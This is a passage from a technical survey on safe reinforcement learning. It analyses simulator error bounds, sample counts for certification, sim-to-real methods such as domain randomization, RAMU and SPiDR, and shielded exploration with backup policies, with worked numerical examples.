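With *e* = 0.001 and *H* = 500, this is 106 steps' worth of cost. With *e* = 0.00002 it is about 2.5, because a 1% chance of separating from the simulation can leave the drone in forbidden airspace for, on average, half of the run. For small errors, the difference grows roughly with the square of the horizon. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape*, a 2021 paper on its E^4 algorithm, extends Kearns and Singh's lemma to expected costs in the same way, so an accurate enough model gives nearly correct estimates of both reward and cost.

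### An event that the simulator lacks

A common fault can produce the lemma's worst case. Suppose a drone's motor can fail in flight with probability 0.002 per step, causing a crash, and the simulator has no motor failures but is otherwise perfect. The one-step error is then 0.002. Over 500 steps, the risk of a crash is 0 in the simulator and 1 − 0.998^500, or about 0.63, in reality. This difference equals the lemma's bound, so tightening the bound requires further assumptions about the environment. Lobel and Parr prove that their own bound is tight with an example of the same form, in which one model never moves between two states and the other has a small chance of moving from the good state to the bad one.

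The example also reveals a slip in a published proof. For their approximate shield, Goodall and Belardinelli derive a limit of half of *He*, which would be 0.5 here, below the true difference of 0.63. Their proof compares the states that the two systems occupy on average over the run. But a crash is permanent, so the probability that one has happened depends on the end of the run, when the two systems have had the most time to diverge. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) repeat the step for *RECREG*, a shield that a later section describes. Engineers who want to keep the model's contribution within half of their total margin *a* can correct for this by requiring a one-step error of at most *a*/(2*H*) instead of *a*/*H*.

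### Two cameras

Sometimes simulator errors matter in only a few steps. Suppose an agent has to cross two doorways, each guarded by a camera with a simulated detection rate of 0.15. Its simulated capture probability is 1 − 0.85² = 0.2775, which is under a limit of 0.3. If both cameras really have the rate *q*, the capture probability is 1 − (1 − *q*)², which exceeds 0.3 when *q* exceeds 1 − √0.7, or about 0.163. The safety claim can therefore bear an error of about 0.013 in each rate.

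The lemma gives nearly the same answer. Errors occur only at the two crossings, so *H* is 2, and the allowance stays within the margin of 0.0225 if *e* is at most 0.011. This limit is slightly stricter than the one from the direct calculation because the lemma also counts errors at the second doorway in runs where the first camera has already caught the agent.

In the flag-collection game, Storm calculated a capture probability of 0.297 for agent 2, against the same limit of 0.3. If the agent makes two guarded crossings and everything else in the model is exact, the lemma allows an error of only 0.0015 at each, so a camera with a stated rate of 0.15 could have a true rate of at most 0.1515.

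Few engineers could measure a camera's detection rate that precisely. Measuring a rate near 0.15 to within 0.013 with 95% confidence takes about 2,900 test crossings, and measuring it to within 0.0015 takes about 218,000. If a camera detects the agent in 15 of 100 test crossings, its true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 23%. At 23%, the agent would have a 41% chance of capture over two crossings.

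### How many simulated runs are enough

The lemma compares the true violation probabilities of two systems. When a simulator is too large for an exact calculation, engineers run it *m* times and count the violations, which adds a sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, gives the number of runs needed. The estimate is within *a* of the simulator's true probability, with a chance of at most *d* of being further off, if

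$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/d)}{2a^2}$$

At 95% confidence, *d* is 0.05, so an accuracy of 0.05 takes 738 runs and an accuracy of 0.01 takes 18,445. The number of runs doesn't depend on the horizon or the number of states, which makes sampling attractive for large simulators. Making the estimate ten times more accurate takes a hundred times as many runs, but runs in a fast simulator take little time.

Goodall and Belardinelli first proved this bound for their Atari shield, assuming the simulator was exact. With a learned world model, the bound applies only to that model. If engineers run the simulator that omits motor failures 18,445 times, they will count no crashes and correctly conclude that the risk in the simulator is very close to zero, but the real risk is still 63%. More runs would estimate the simulator's risk more precisely without bringing the estimate closer to the real risk.

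A complete calculation must therefore allow for both simulator error and sampling error. For the 5% limit over 500 steps, engineers could allow one percentage point for simulator error, which requires *e* to be at most 0.00002, and another for sampling error, which requires 18,445 runs. The policy then passes if it violates the constraint in at most 3% of the simulated runs.

Goodall and Belardinelli split the margin the same way in their later Atari shield. The shield tolerates a total error of 0.09 over 30 steps, half for sampling and half for the model. By Hoeffding's inequality, its 512 runs keep the sampling error within 0.045 with at least 75% confidence. With the proof corrected, keeping the model's error within its half requires a one-step error of at most 0.0015 in every state. They argue that training the world model reduces an upper bound on this error, but that doesn't show how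 small the error becomes.

They also calculate how many visits would make a model estimated by counting accurate enough. For a grid with four actions and four possible outcomes per action, their formula requires about 46 million visits to each action in a state to bring the one-step error down to 0.0015 with 95% confidence. Their agents took 10 million steps in all of training. The proof in *RECREG* needs fewer visits because the number grows in proportion to the number of possible next states rather than its square, but it still grows with the square of the horizon. For long runs, engineers therefore can't get a small enough *e* by counting alone. They also need other knowledge, such as that the drone can only move to a neighbouring cell, or that the wind is the same over a whole field.

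### What real trials can certify

Trials in the real environment need no estimate of *e*, because they include whatever the simulator lacks. About 300 runs without a violation support a violation rate below 1% with 95% confidence, since a policy with a true rate of 1% would achieve this only 4.9% of the time (0.99^300). The same claim takes about 473 runs in total if one violation occurs, and about 628 if two do. Engineers have to fix the number of permitted violations before they start, because extending the test each time it fails lowers the confidence below 95%.

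Three hundred clean runs of 500 steps each give 150,000 clean steps, which by the same calculation support an average rate of at most 0.00002 violations per step. This matches the one-step error that the lemma requires for a 1% allowance. But the lemma requires that accuracy in every state, while the trials test only the states this policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. The results also don't carry over to other policies, and an agent that updates its policy after every episode may never complete 300 runs with the same one.

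Real trials detect large faults quickly. The drone with the unmodelled motor failure crashes in 63% of its real runs, so three runs have a 95% chance of revealing the fault, but only by crashing the drone. Certification doesn't replace safe exploration, because the engineers need reason to believe the policy is reasonably safe before they start the trials.

A good policy can also fail the test. A policy with a true violation rate of 1 in 300 has only about a 37% chance of completing 300 runs without a violation. To have a 90% chance of passing, a policy needs a true rate of about 0.035%, nearly thirty times below the limit the test certifies. A simulator is useful for choosing which policies are worth testing, even if it is too inaccurate to certify them.

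### When the worst case is too pessimistic

The lemma assumes that every error occurs in the worst place and that nothing corrects it. Sometimes a simulator with a large one-step error still gives a good estimate of risk. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, a 2024 paper on learned models, states a version of the lemma that weights each error by how often it occurs and how much it matters. For violations it becomes

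$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{real run}}\left[\,\Big|\sum_{s'} \big(P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\,\hat x(s',H-h)\Big|\,\right]$$

Here *P* is the real probability of the next state, *P̂* is the simulator's, and *x̂*(*s*′, *H* − *h*) is the simulator's probability of a violation in the remaining steps. The average is over the states and actions that occur at step *h* in reality, so errors in states the policy never visits don't count. Neither do errors that swap one next state for an equally safe one, such as when the simulated wind blows a drone right over an empty field and the real wind blows it left.

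Suppose the drone spends 490 of its 500 steps over open ground, where the one-step error is 0.05 but the simulated risk differs by at most 0.001 between the possible next cells. These steps add at most 490 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.0245 to the difference. The other 10 steps are beside a building, where a drift could turn a safe flight into a crash, but the one-step error is only 0.002, so they add at most 10 × 0.002 × 1 = 0.02. The total is at most about 0.045, whereas the uniform bound with *e* = 0.05 is practically 1. Engineers with limited measurement time should therefore spend it near the building.

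Errors can also cancel across steps. Without the absolute value signs, the expression exactly equals the real risk minus the simulated risk, so overestimating the danger at one doorway can offset underestimating it at another. This cancellation is a weak basis for a safety claim, because a policy that uses only the second doorway loses the offset.

The weighted version depends on the states that the policy visits in reality, which nobody knows before running it. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2022, gives a variant that uses data from an earlier policy. It measures the model's average error on those data and adds a term for the difference between the two policies. That term can be large. If the new policy departs from the old one on 1% of steps, the chance of at least one departure in 500 steps is 99%, and the old data may not cover what happens afterward.

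Many physical systems also recover from small errors, which the lemma doesn't account for. Suppose the simulator misplaces a robot by 1 centimeter at each step, and the robot's controller removes half of any deviation before the next step. The simulated and real positions never differ by more than 2 centimeters. Yet the two predictions may not overlap. If the simulator predicts one exact position and the robot always stops a millimeter away, *e* is 1, and the lemma puts no limit on the difference. Continuous systems therefore need a measure of how far apart two predictions are, such as the Wasserstein distance behind a cost bound in the next section.

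### When there is no valid error bound

Setting the error bound too low is more dangerous than making the calculation too conservative. Engineers often use a simulator's average error as *e*, but a low average can hide a large error in one state. If the one-step error is 0.5 in one state out of 500 and zero elsewhere, the average is 0.001. A policy that passes through the bad state on every run could have a risk 50 percentage points higher than the simulated one. Training makes such a policy more likely because it tends to exploit a simulator's errors.

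Engineers can handle places with no data by treating them as if they were unsafe. Suppose they have established a one-step error of at most *e* for a certain set of states and actions, the measured region, and know nothing about the rest. The side-by-side argument still works up to the moment when the simulated run leaves the region, so

$$\Pr_{\text{real}}[\text{violation}] \;\le\; \Pr_{\text{sim}}[\text{violation or leaving the region}] + 1-(1-e)^H$$

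All the terms on the right come from the simulator and the measurements. If the simulated drone crashes in 1% of runs and leaves the region in another 2%, and *e* is 0.00002 over 500 steps, the real risk is at most 4%. As the agent gathers data, the region grows and the policy has more room. But the formula doesn't show how to safely gather data outside the region, and it holds only if the measurements inside it remain valid.

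That last condition fails if the real environment changes. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, point out that methods for moving policies from simulation to reality assume a known bound on the simulator's error. They study a case in which no such bound is available because an unobserved variable, such as customer demand, drifts after engineers fit the simulator. Their example is a retailer that uses a simulator to decide how much stock each store should order. If a store keeps its old order and sells out, the data don't show whether a larger order would have sold too.

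Recalibrating the simulator with new data from the current policy does not solve this problem. The data contain no outcomes for actions the policy never takes, so the simulator keeps its old estimates for them. Parikh and colleagues prove that if such an action steadily becomes better than the one in use, the total loss grows with the square of the horizon, because the loss in each period keeps rising. They also prove that no analysis of the collected data can detect a change that affects only a state-action pair missing from those data.

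The same blind spot matters for safety when an untried action becomes more dangerous. The change does no harm while the agent avoids the action, but an agent that explores will eventually try it, relying on an estimate that has not been checked against recent data. In the setting that Parikh and colleagues describe, the hidden variable also makes an action's average outcome depend on which policy has been running, so the simulator error that engineers measure under one policy may understate the error under the next.

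Their remedy is to deliberately try other actions. In an experiment, the operator picks a sample of stores for a fixed period and assigns their orders at random, while the other stores keep the current policy. Parikh and colleagues prove that any method that can find a hidden change risks some loss, because if nothing has changed and the untried action is worse, every trial lowers performance. In their simulated fleet of vending machines, experiments had the highest value in most scenarios where stocking mistakes were expensive and the shift in demand reached many machines. When mistakes were cheap, no strategy improved on the original policy by more than a few percent.

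The losses in that study are financial, but a bad trial with a drone or a car can also cause physical harm. Parikh and colleagues limit the losses with a budget, but they calculate each trial's expected loss in the recalibrated simulator, so the budget bounds the loss only if the real system hasn't changed. If it has, a trial that fits the budget in the simulator may lose much more in reality.

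## Training in simulation with a margin for its errors

Sometimes even a carefully limited real-world trial is too dangerous. The policy must then learn entirely in simulation and still meet its safety constraint the first time it runs on the real system, which researchers call zero-shot transfer. Engineers can't get real data in time to correct the simulator, so they have to allow for its errors during training.

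### Why an average over simulators can mislead

The most common way to prepare a policy for a simulator's errors is domain randomization. Engineers train the policy in many versions of the simulator, each with physical parameters drawn at random from ranges they choose. A model car, for example, might practise on floors with different grip. The method is popular because it needs only a plausible range for each parameter, it hardly changes the training program, and graphics processors can run the versions in parallel.

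If the task has a safety constraint, the usual approach limits the average cost over all versions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big] \le d$$

Here ξ is one draw of the parameters, *C*_ξ(π) is the expected total cost of policy π in the simulator with those parameters, and *d* is the limit.

But the real car will drive on one particular floor. Suppose the engineers train with two equally likely simulators, one with a grippy floor and one with a slippery floor. The limit is 5, and the agent can learn either of two policies.

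| Policy | Cost, grippy floor | Cost, slippery floor | Average cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 100 |
| Slow | 1 | 3 | 2 | 70 |

Domain randomization selects the fast policy, because its average cost is under the limit and its reward is higher. If the real floor is slippery, its cost is 9, almost twice the limit. The slow policy would have met the limit on either floor. Adding more simulators doesn't solve the problem. If one floor in ten is slippery, a policy with a cost of 45 there and zero elsewhere still averages 4.5, which is under the limit.

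Transfer can be unsafe even without averaging over different simulators. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) constructs a case in which all the simulators are identical and slightly wrong. A rewarding action leads to a costly state with probability 0.55 in simulation and 0.60 in reality, and a less rewarding action does so with probability 0.50 in simulation and 0.55 in reality. If the limit on this probability is 0.55, domain randomization picks the more rewarding action and breaks the limit on the real system.

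Training on a wider range of parameters may not help either. In a simulated race-car task, As and colleagues widened the range of the throttle parameter, which controls how fast the car can go, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The policy still broke the constraint when they tested it in a more realistic simulator.

### Lowering the limit during training

The simplest margin is a stricter limit in simulation than in reality. This works with any training program and takes no extra computing, but the engineers have to decide how much stricter to make it. In the example, a training limit of 3 would reject the fast policy and accept the slow one, but they could choose 3 only if they already knew both policies' costs on the slippery floor. To be certain of covering either policy, the margin has to match the largest underestimate, which is 4.5 for the fast policy. The training limit would then be 0.5, which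 would also reject the slow policy, although its cost never exceeds 3.

Sometimes engineers can calculate the margin from theory. For a drone with a simplified model, Rabiei and colleagues proved a bound on the extra risk caused by imperfect control of the tilt, and they suggest subtracting it from the permitted risk before training. With the values used earlier for the smooth policy, the extra risk is 3 percentage points, so a policy that must stay below 5% risk in reality has to stay below 2% in the simplified model. For the jerkier policy the extra risk is 21 points, so no training limit is strict enough. The calculation is also partly circular, because the margin depends on how abruptly the policy changes the requested tilt, which engineers know only after training.

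Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated drone that had to fly to a point on the boundary of the permitted area. They varied the speed and damping of its tilt controller and ran 100 flights for each combination. The drone crossed the boundary only with controllers that were both slow and poorly damped. These results support the link between poor control and violations, but they don't confirm the guarantee. The theorem limits the expected number of unsafe steps in a whole run to 0.025, whereas the training program limited the average cost per step to 0.025, so a policy that spent 2% of every run beyond the boundary would have met the training limit.

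As and colleagues trained policies for a real race car with the limit lowered to 7.5 and to 0. Both policies had lower real costs than before but still violated the constraint. With a limit of 0, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the limit even in simulation. As and colleagues also say that lowering the limit has the same effect as adding a fixed cost at every step, even where the simulator is accurate.

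### Preparing for the worst simulator

Worst-case training, also called robust training, requires the policy to meet the limit in every model in a chosen set:

$$\max_{\xi} C_{\xi}(\pi) \le d$$

In the example, this rejects the fast policy because of its cost of 9 and accepts the slow one. It also gives the most direct guarantee. If the real environment is in the set, the policy is safe there, even if the engineers misjudged how likely each floor was.

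Training this way is harder because the program has to search for the worst model again as the policy changes, and the worst model for safety may differ from the worst for reward. For example, a light car might skid most often while a heavy car earns the least reward. According to As and colleagues, two teams' algorithms from 2024 provably find safe policies in this setting, but robust methods typically require engineers to change their training programs significantly.

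The choice of set also matters. If the engineers add an icy floor on which the slow policy costs 6, neither policy qualifies, even if the car will never drive on ice. If they leave out a floor that the car does drive on, the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

A risk measure averages over the possible models but gives more weight to those with high costs, so it falls between the average and the worst case. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) uses this idea in a method called RAMU, which needs only one training environment.

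RAMU creates its alternative models from recorded steps. For each step, it makes five altered copies of the state the agent reached by scaling the change in each coordinate by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. If a car moved 10 centimetres, the copies place it between 8 and 12 centimetres from where it started. A neural network estimates the future cost from each copy, and RAMU takes a weighted average of the five estimates. With the setting that Queeney and Benosman chose, the weights from highest cost to lowest are about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. For rewards, the lowest estimate gets the most weight.

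With two models, the same setting gives the worse one a weight of 77%. Applying these weights to whole runs in the example gives the fast policy a cost of about 7.0, which is over the limit, and the slow policy a cost of about 2.5. RAMU itself applies the weights at every step, so the caution they add accumulates over the run.

Queeney and Benosman prove that their method, RAMU, is equivalent to limiting the worst average cost over a set of distributions that each reweight the original models, so training does not have to search for a worst case. But the guarantee concerns averages over the chosen models, and As and colleagues classify RAMU as lacking a formal safety guarantee for this or a similar reason. The alternative models may also leave out a simple danger. They multiply each simulated change by a factor, which has no effect if the change is zero. A drone hovering in still air therefore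 stays in place in all five copies, and none of them includes a sideways gust.

Queeney and Benosman compared several methods on five simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a four-legged robot run. They trained each policy, then tested it in environments with altered physics. They counted a policy as safe if it met the limit on total cost.

| Training method | Safe policies | Reward | Cost |
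|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained training in one simulator | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization, same parameter as in the tests | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU with equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU with more weight on bad outcomes | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Training with an adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Reward and cost are relative to the first row. Domain randomization helped a lot when the engineers varied the parameter that later changed, but very little when they varied another one. The adversary, a form of worst-case training that takes little compute, was a second policy that took control 5% of the time during training and tried to raise the cost. It would be dangerous on a real robot. Avoiding that danger is one of RAMU's main advantages, but it matters less to engineers who train only in simulation,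 where a crash does no harm. With every method, at least 18% of the policies broke the limit.

### Charging for disagreement between simulators

As and colleagues wanted a margin that is large only where the simulator is unreliable. Their method, SPiDR, is short for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization". It starts from a bound on the real cost:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\, W_{\xi}(s,a)\Big]$$

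The first term is the average cost that domain randomization already limits. In the second, *W*_ξ(*s*, *a*) is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the one-step error, it stays small when the simulator's predictions are only slightly off. The constant *L* limits how much the expected future cost can change when the state shifts by one unit, and γ is the discount factor. The inner average is over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in simulation.

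The multiplier comes from adding up errors over a run, as in the simulation lemma. An error of *W* in one step can change the later cost by at most *LW*, and the discounted weights of all these errors add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the multiplier is 99*L* when γ = 0.99. If *L* is 0.5 per metre and the distance is 1 centimetre at every step, the real cost can exceed the simulated cost by about 0.5. With this margin added, a policy with a simulated cost of 4.4 passes a limit of 5, but it fails if the distance is 2 centimetres, because the margin doubles to about 1.

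To use the bound in training, As and colleagues take the largest distance for any of the simulators, multiply it by the multiplier, and add the result to the cost of each step. They prove that a policy that meets the limit with this added cost also meets it in reality. The margin is a hundred times larger than the bound requires, because the factor of 99 already covers the whole run but is applied at every step. Adding γ*LW* per step would be enough. The theorem still holds because the extra margin only makes the constraint stricter.

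Without real data, however, nobody knows *W* or *L*. SPiDR therefore estimates the charge from the simulators alone.

1. Draw many simulators with random parameters, as in ordinary domain randomization. For each of them, draw a group of *n* additional simulators.
2. Run the policy in each main simulator. At every step, send the same state and action to the *n* additional simulators and collect their predictions for the next state.
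3. Calculate the variance of these predictions for each coordinate of the state and add the variances together to get *v*.
4. Record a cost of *c* + λ*v* for the step, where *c* is the ordinary cost and λ is a number that the engineers choose.
5. Train the policy on these runs with any algorithm that handles a cost limit.

If two additional simulators predict that a braking car will stop at 1.00 and 1.20 metres, the variance is 0.01, and with λ = 45 the penalty is 0.45. If they predict 1.00 and 1.02 metres, the penalty is 0.0045. The agent therefore learns to avoid hard braking at high speed before it learns to avoid gentle driving.

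This is almost as easy to use as domain randomization, since only the recorded cost changes. In three simulated tasks, groups of eight or more kept the cost within the limit, and groups of up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

The safety theorem is about the true distance, so the method needs another result to connect it to the variance. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the largest distance for any simulator at a given state and action satisfies

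$$W_{\max} \;\le\; k_1 v + k_2 \varepsilon + r_n$$

Here *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants, and ε measures how far reality and the individual simulators may be from the blend of all simulators. The last term, *r*ₙ, accounts for the limited size of the groups and shrinks as they grow. The proof also assumes that the predictions always vary by at least some minimum amount, so a large enough λ can cover all three terms.

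The proof has two limits when applied to an actual robot. The allowance *r*ₙ grows with the number of states, and a robot's continuous position gives it infinitely many. The theory also assumes a finite *L*, which rules out a future cost that jumps between neighboring states. In the experiments, the race car's cost rises suddenly when it hits an obstacle, and the Go1's cost switches from 0 to 1 when a joint crosses a threshold. The theory therefore explains why the charge should help, but experiments are needed to show whether it is large enough for these robots.

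### A race car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a fast remote-controlled car and on the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving the arena, and harder collisions had a higher cost. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn, with a cost of 1 for each step in which any joint came too close to the end of its range. They trained policies in simulation with five random seeds, then ran each policy five times on the car or ten times on the Go1.

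Policies trained with plain domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it on both real robots, while SPiDR's policies met it on both. In a figure from the paper's first version, As and colleagues mark domain randomization's costs on the robots as 6.2 and 26.1 times higher than SPiDR's. Judging by the order and scales of the panels, 6.2 is for the race car and 26.1 for the Go1. Domain randomization must have exceeded the limit by smaller factors, because SPiDR's costs were below the limit.

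On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward, because the faster policies from domain randomization often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and reality. With a different learning algorithm, SPiDR also met the limit on the Go1, and domain randomization again met it only in simulation. RAMU's policies followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, whereas SPiDR's never fell. This comparison is not quite fair, because RAMU trained in a single simulator without randomization. As and colleagues note that the two could be combined.

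The real trials were few and measured average cost, so they give little evidence about rare violations. The choice of λ also weakens the claim of safety on first contact. As and colleagues pick a range in which λ*v* is about as large as an ordinary cost. They then test on the real robot, starting with the largest λ and lowering it until the measured cost approaches the limit. They argue that the first run is safe if the starting value is large enough, and that later runs only improve performance. But simulation alone can't show whether the starting value is large enough. The smallest value above zero that they report for the car, 45, met the limit.

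The simulated tests covered six tasks, including driving, walking and navigation around hazards. As and colleagues trained each policy in one set of simulators and tested it in another with different physics. SPiDR met the limit in all six tasks, while domain randomization and training in a single simulator failed in all six. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the four tasks from the benchmark that Queeney and Benosman used, but broke the limit in the race-car task.

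### Effects that every simulator lacks

The variance *v* measures how much the simulators differ. If they all leave out the same effect, their predictions can be similar but wrong, and the penalty stays small. For example, if every simulator of the delivery drone keeps the battery at full voltage, SPiDR's penalty for climbing over a roof will be no larger at the end of a long flight than at the start.

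As and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming what they call a mild sim-to-real gap. For every state and action, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real prediction to the blend of simulated predictions, which measures how much the two distributions differ, must be at most ε. The divergence is infinite if a next state can occur in reality but has zero probability in the blend. A drone whose motor can fail in reality but never fails in any simulator therefore violates the assumption, however small the risk. If the real motor fails with probability 0.002 per step and the blend gives 0.0001, the divergence is about 0.004, so the assumption can hold only if ε is at least that large. Confirming either case requires real data or an independent reason to trust the range of simulators.

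The example with identical simulators has the same problem. The costly state and the harmless one lie one unit apart, so with a large group of simulators, *v* is about 0.2475 for the rewarding action and 0.25 for the safer one. All of this variance comes from chance within each simulator, and the safer action gets the slightly larger penalty. SPiDR then acts like lowering the limit by a fixed amount, and choosing λ is as hard as choosing that amount.

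A missing effect doesn't always defeat the method, though. In the simulated race-car task, the training simulators left out the forces between tyres and ground, and the test simulator included them. SPiDR was the only method that met the limit, probably because the missing forces matter most at high speed and in sharp turns, where differences in throttle also make the simulators disagree. In a task where a cart has to swing up a pole, As and colleagues similarly found that the simulators disagreed most when the pole was nearly upright, because small differences matter most there. SPiDR can therefore protect against an unmodelled effect if the effect is dangerous in the same places where the modelled parameters matter, which isn't the case for the empty battery.

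Engineers who suspect a missing effect can add a rough version of it to some of the simulators. For example, varying the battery voltage across simulators would make them disagree about the climb. How the engineers add a rare event matters. If each of eight additional simulators includes a motor failure with probability 0.002 per step, at least one of them predicts a failure in only 1.6% of steps, and the penalty for the other steps doesn't include the danger. If one of the eight instead has a failed motor from the start, the simulators disagree at every step.

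### What the caution costs

Any added penalty shrinks the set of policies the agent may choose from, and the agent may avoid places that are uncertain in simulation but safe in reality. The theorem doesn't limit how much reward this can lose. The loss was small in most of SPiDR's experiments, but the result depends on λ. In a simulated pole-balancing task, a λ of 0.6 kept the cost within the limit for every range of motor strength that As and colleagues tried, but reduced the reward somewhat. The value that worked on the race car was 75 times larger, so a λ that suits one robot is a poor guide to the right value for another.

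If λ is too large, there may be no policy that meets the limit. As and colleagues assume that one exists. If none does, the only remedies they see are improving the simulator or learning safely on the real system.

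## Exploring the real system with a backup policy

An agent that learns on the real system can correct its simulator's errors, but it has to take real actions to get the data. Most methods for keeping those actions safe share one scheme. The engineers supply a cautious backup policy that they believe to be safe, along with a model that attaches an error margin to each prediction. Before each action, a program makes a pessimistic forecast of what would happen if the agent took the action and then switched to the backup policy. The action goes ahead only if the forecast is safe. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over immediately, while it can still recover the system. Each run adds data, which narrows the error margins and allows the agent a wider range of actions on the next run.

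Shields that learn from experience alone, such as those of He and colleagues, cannot recognise violations until the agent has caused some. A backup policy is meant to avoid this, because the agent explores only states from which the backup policy can return it to safety.

### How the safe region and the model enlarge each other

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, describe the scheme as a loop. Their model gives, for each state *x* and action *u*, a set of possible next states, written *f̂*(*x*, *u*). They call the model well calibrated if this set always contains the true next state. A feasible zone is a set *Z* of state-action pairs that the agent may use. Every state in it must satisfy the safety constraint, and every pair must meet the condition

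$$\hat f(x,u) \subseteq \{x' : \text{some action } u' \text{ has } (x',u') \in Z\}$$

Every state that a permitted action might lead to also has a permitted action. This condition is easier to meet when the sets of possible next states are smaller, so a more precise model has a larger feasible zone. The agent can collect data only inside the zone, so a larger zone in turn leads to a more precise model.

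A cart that has to stop before a wall, 10 metres from where it starts to brake, shows how the loop works. The engineers know that the cart stops within 2 metres from a speed of 1 metre per second, and that each extra metre per second adds at most 4 metres to the stopping distance. At 3 metres per second the cart needs at most 2 + 2 × 4 = 10 metres, so it may try that speed. Suppose it actually stops in 6 metres. It may then try 4 metres per second, because it needs at most 6 + 4 = 10 metres. It stops in 8 metres at that speed, so it may try 4.5 next. The permitted speed approaches 5 metres per second, at which the cart needs all 10 metres, and the cart never hits the wall.

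The process can also stop too early. Suppose a robot always jumps 2 metres and should learn to cross a ditch 1.5 metres wide. It can practise only where it lands on solid ground, so its nearest practice jump starts 2 metres before the edge. If the engineers know only that the length of a jump changes by at most 0.3 metres for every metre the robot moves, a jump from the edge could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.6 metres long. The shortest would land in the ditch, so the robot never tries to cross, even though the real jump would succeed. More practice on the near side won't help. With a limit of 0.2 metres per metre, the shortest possible jump would be 1.6 metres, and the robot could cross.

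Yang and colleagues call the stopping point an equilibrium, where the zone is the largest the model allows and the model is as precise as data from the zone can make it. Their algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration, alternates between calculating the largest zone and reducing the model's uncertainty. They prove that the zone never shrinks and the uncertainty never grows along the way. The zone at equilibrium may still be much smaller than the region that is truly safe. To expand it further, engineers need something from outside this process, such as a tighter limit on how quickly the dynamics can change, or a net over the ditch.

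Yang and colleagues also prove that the zone cannot grow past its current maximum unless data from inside it can reduce the model's uncertainty outside it, which requires some assumption of continuity. If a model estimates each state and action separately by counting outcomes, data on one pair doesn't improve its estimates for any other. An agent using such a model would never try a new action if it treated untried actions pessimistically, and would have no protection on the first try if it didn't.

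In experiments on classic control tasks, the algorithm expanded its zones without a violation and reached equilibrium within a few rounds. The theory covers only deterministic environments, where one observation shows what an action does in a given state. With random disturbances, some uncertainty remains after any finite number of trials, so in practice exploration stops earlier.

### A return route calculated in advance

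Control engineers can sometimes supply a backup policy that comes with its own guarantee. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) assume a simple controller that steers the system back towards a resting point, and an invariant set around that point. Once the system is inside this set, the controller keeps it there under any permitted disturbance.

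The rest of the dynamics are unknown, and the agent learns them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a mean and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows with distance from them. Each time the agent proposes an action, the shield does the following.

1. It predicts the distribution of the next state from the measured state and the proposed action.
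2. It predicts up to *N* further steps under the backup controller, carrying the uncertainty of each step into the next.
3. It checks that the likely range of states at every step lies within the safety limits, and that the range at the last step lies inside the invariant set.
4. If both checks succeed, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

For an upper limit *b* on one coordinate of the state, the third step tests whether

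$$\mu(t) + z\,\sigma(t) \le b$$

where μ(*t*) and σ(*t*) are the predicted mean and standard deviation, and *z* depends on the tolerated risk. A tolerance of 0.00001 gives *z* ≈ 4.26. If the limit is 2.4 metres and the predicted position is 1.8 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1, the test value is 2.23 and the action passes. With a standard deviation of 0.15 it is 2.44, and the backup controller takes over.

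The formula takes the same amount of computation for any tolerance, whereas a shield that samples simulated runs needs more of them as the tolerance falls. To show with 99% confidence that an action's risk is below 0.00001, the shield would need about 460,000 simulated runs of that action without a safety violation.

After collecting real data, the agent refits the model and trains its policy on short runs simulated with the model, where a crash does no harm. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that if every run starts in the invariant set and the tolerances for the individual actions add up to ε, the probability of a violation during the run is at most ε. When an action fails the check, the agent still has a route back, because the check on the previous action established one.

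However, the calculation applies the tolerance separately to each predicted step, and a recovery of *N* steps can go wrong at any of them. With a tolerance of 0.0001 and 100 steps, as in one of the experiments, the risk that a single recovery fails could in principle reach 1%. Dividing the tolerance by 100 would fix this, and for a single limit it would only raise *z* from 3.72 to 4.75.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and driving around obstacles, with five runs each. At the end of training, the shielded agent caused no violations in any task. In seven, it earned or tied for the highest reward among the methods without violations. Violations did occur early in training, when the model was still poorly calibrated. The agent also collects its first data by taking random actions.

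The hardest task was a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling. The shield overrode the agent at every one of the 1,000 steps, so the robot collected the full reward for staying upright but never learned to hop. The invariant set was so small that the agent could not explore beyond where it started. Goodall and Belardinelli describe calculating larger invariant sets for such robots as an open problem.

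### Starting from a policy trained in a simulator

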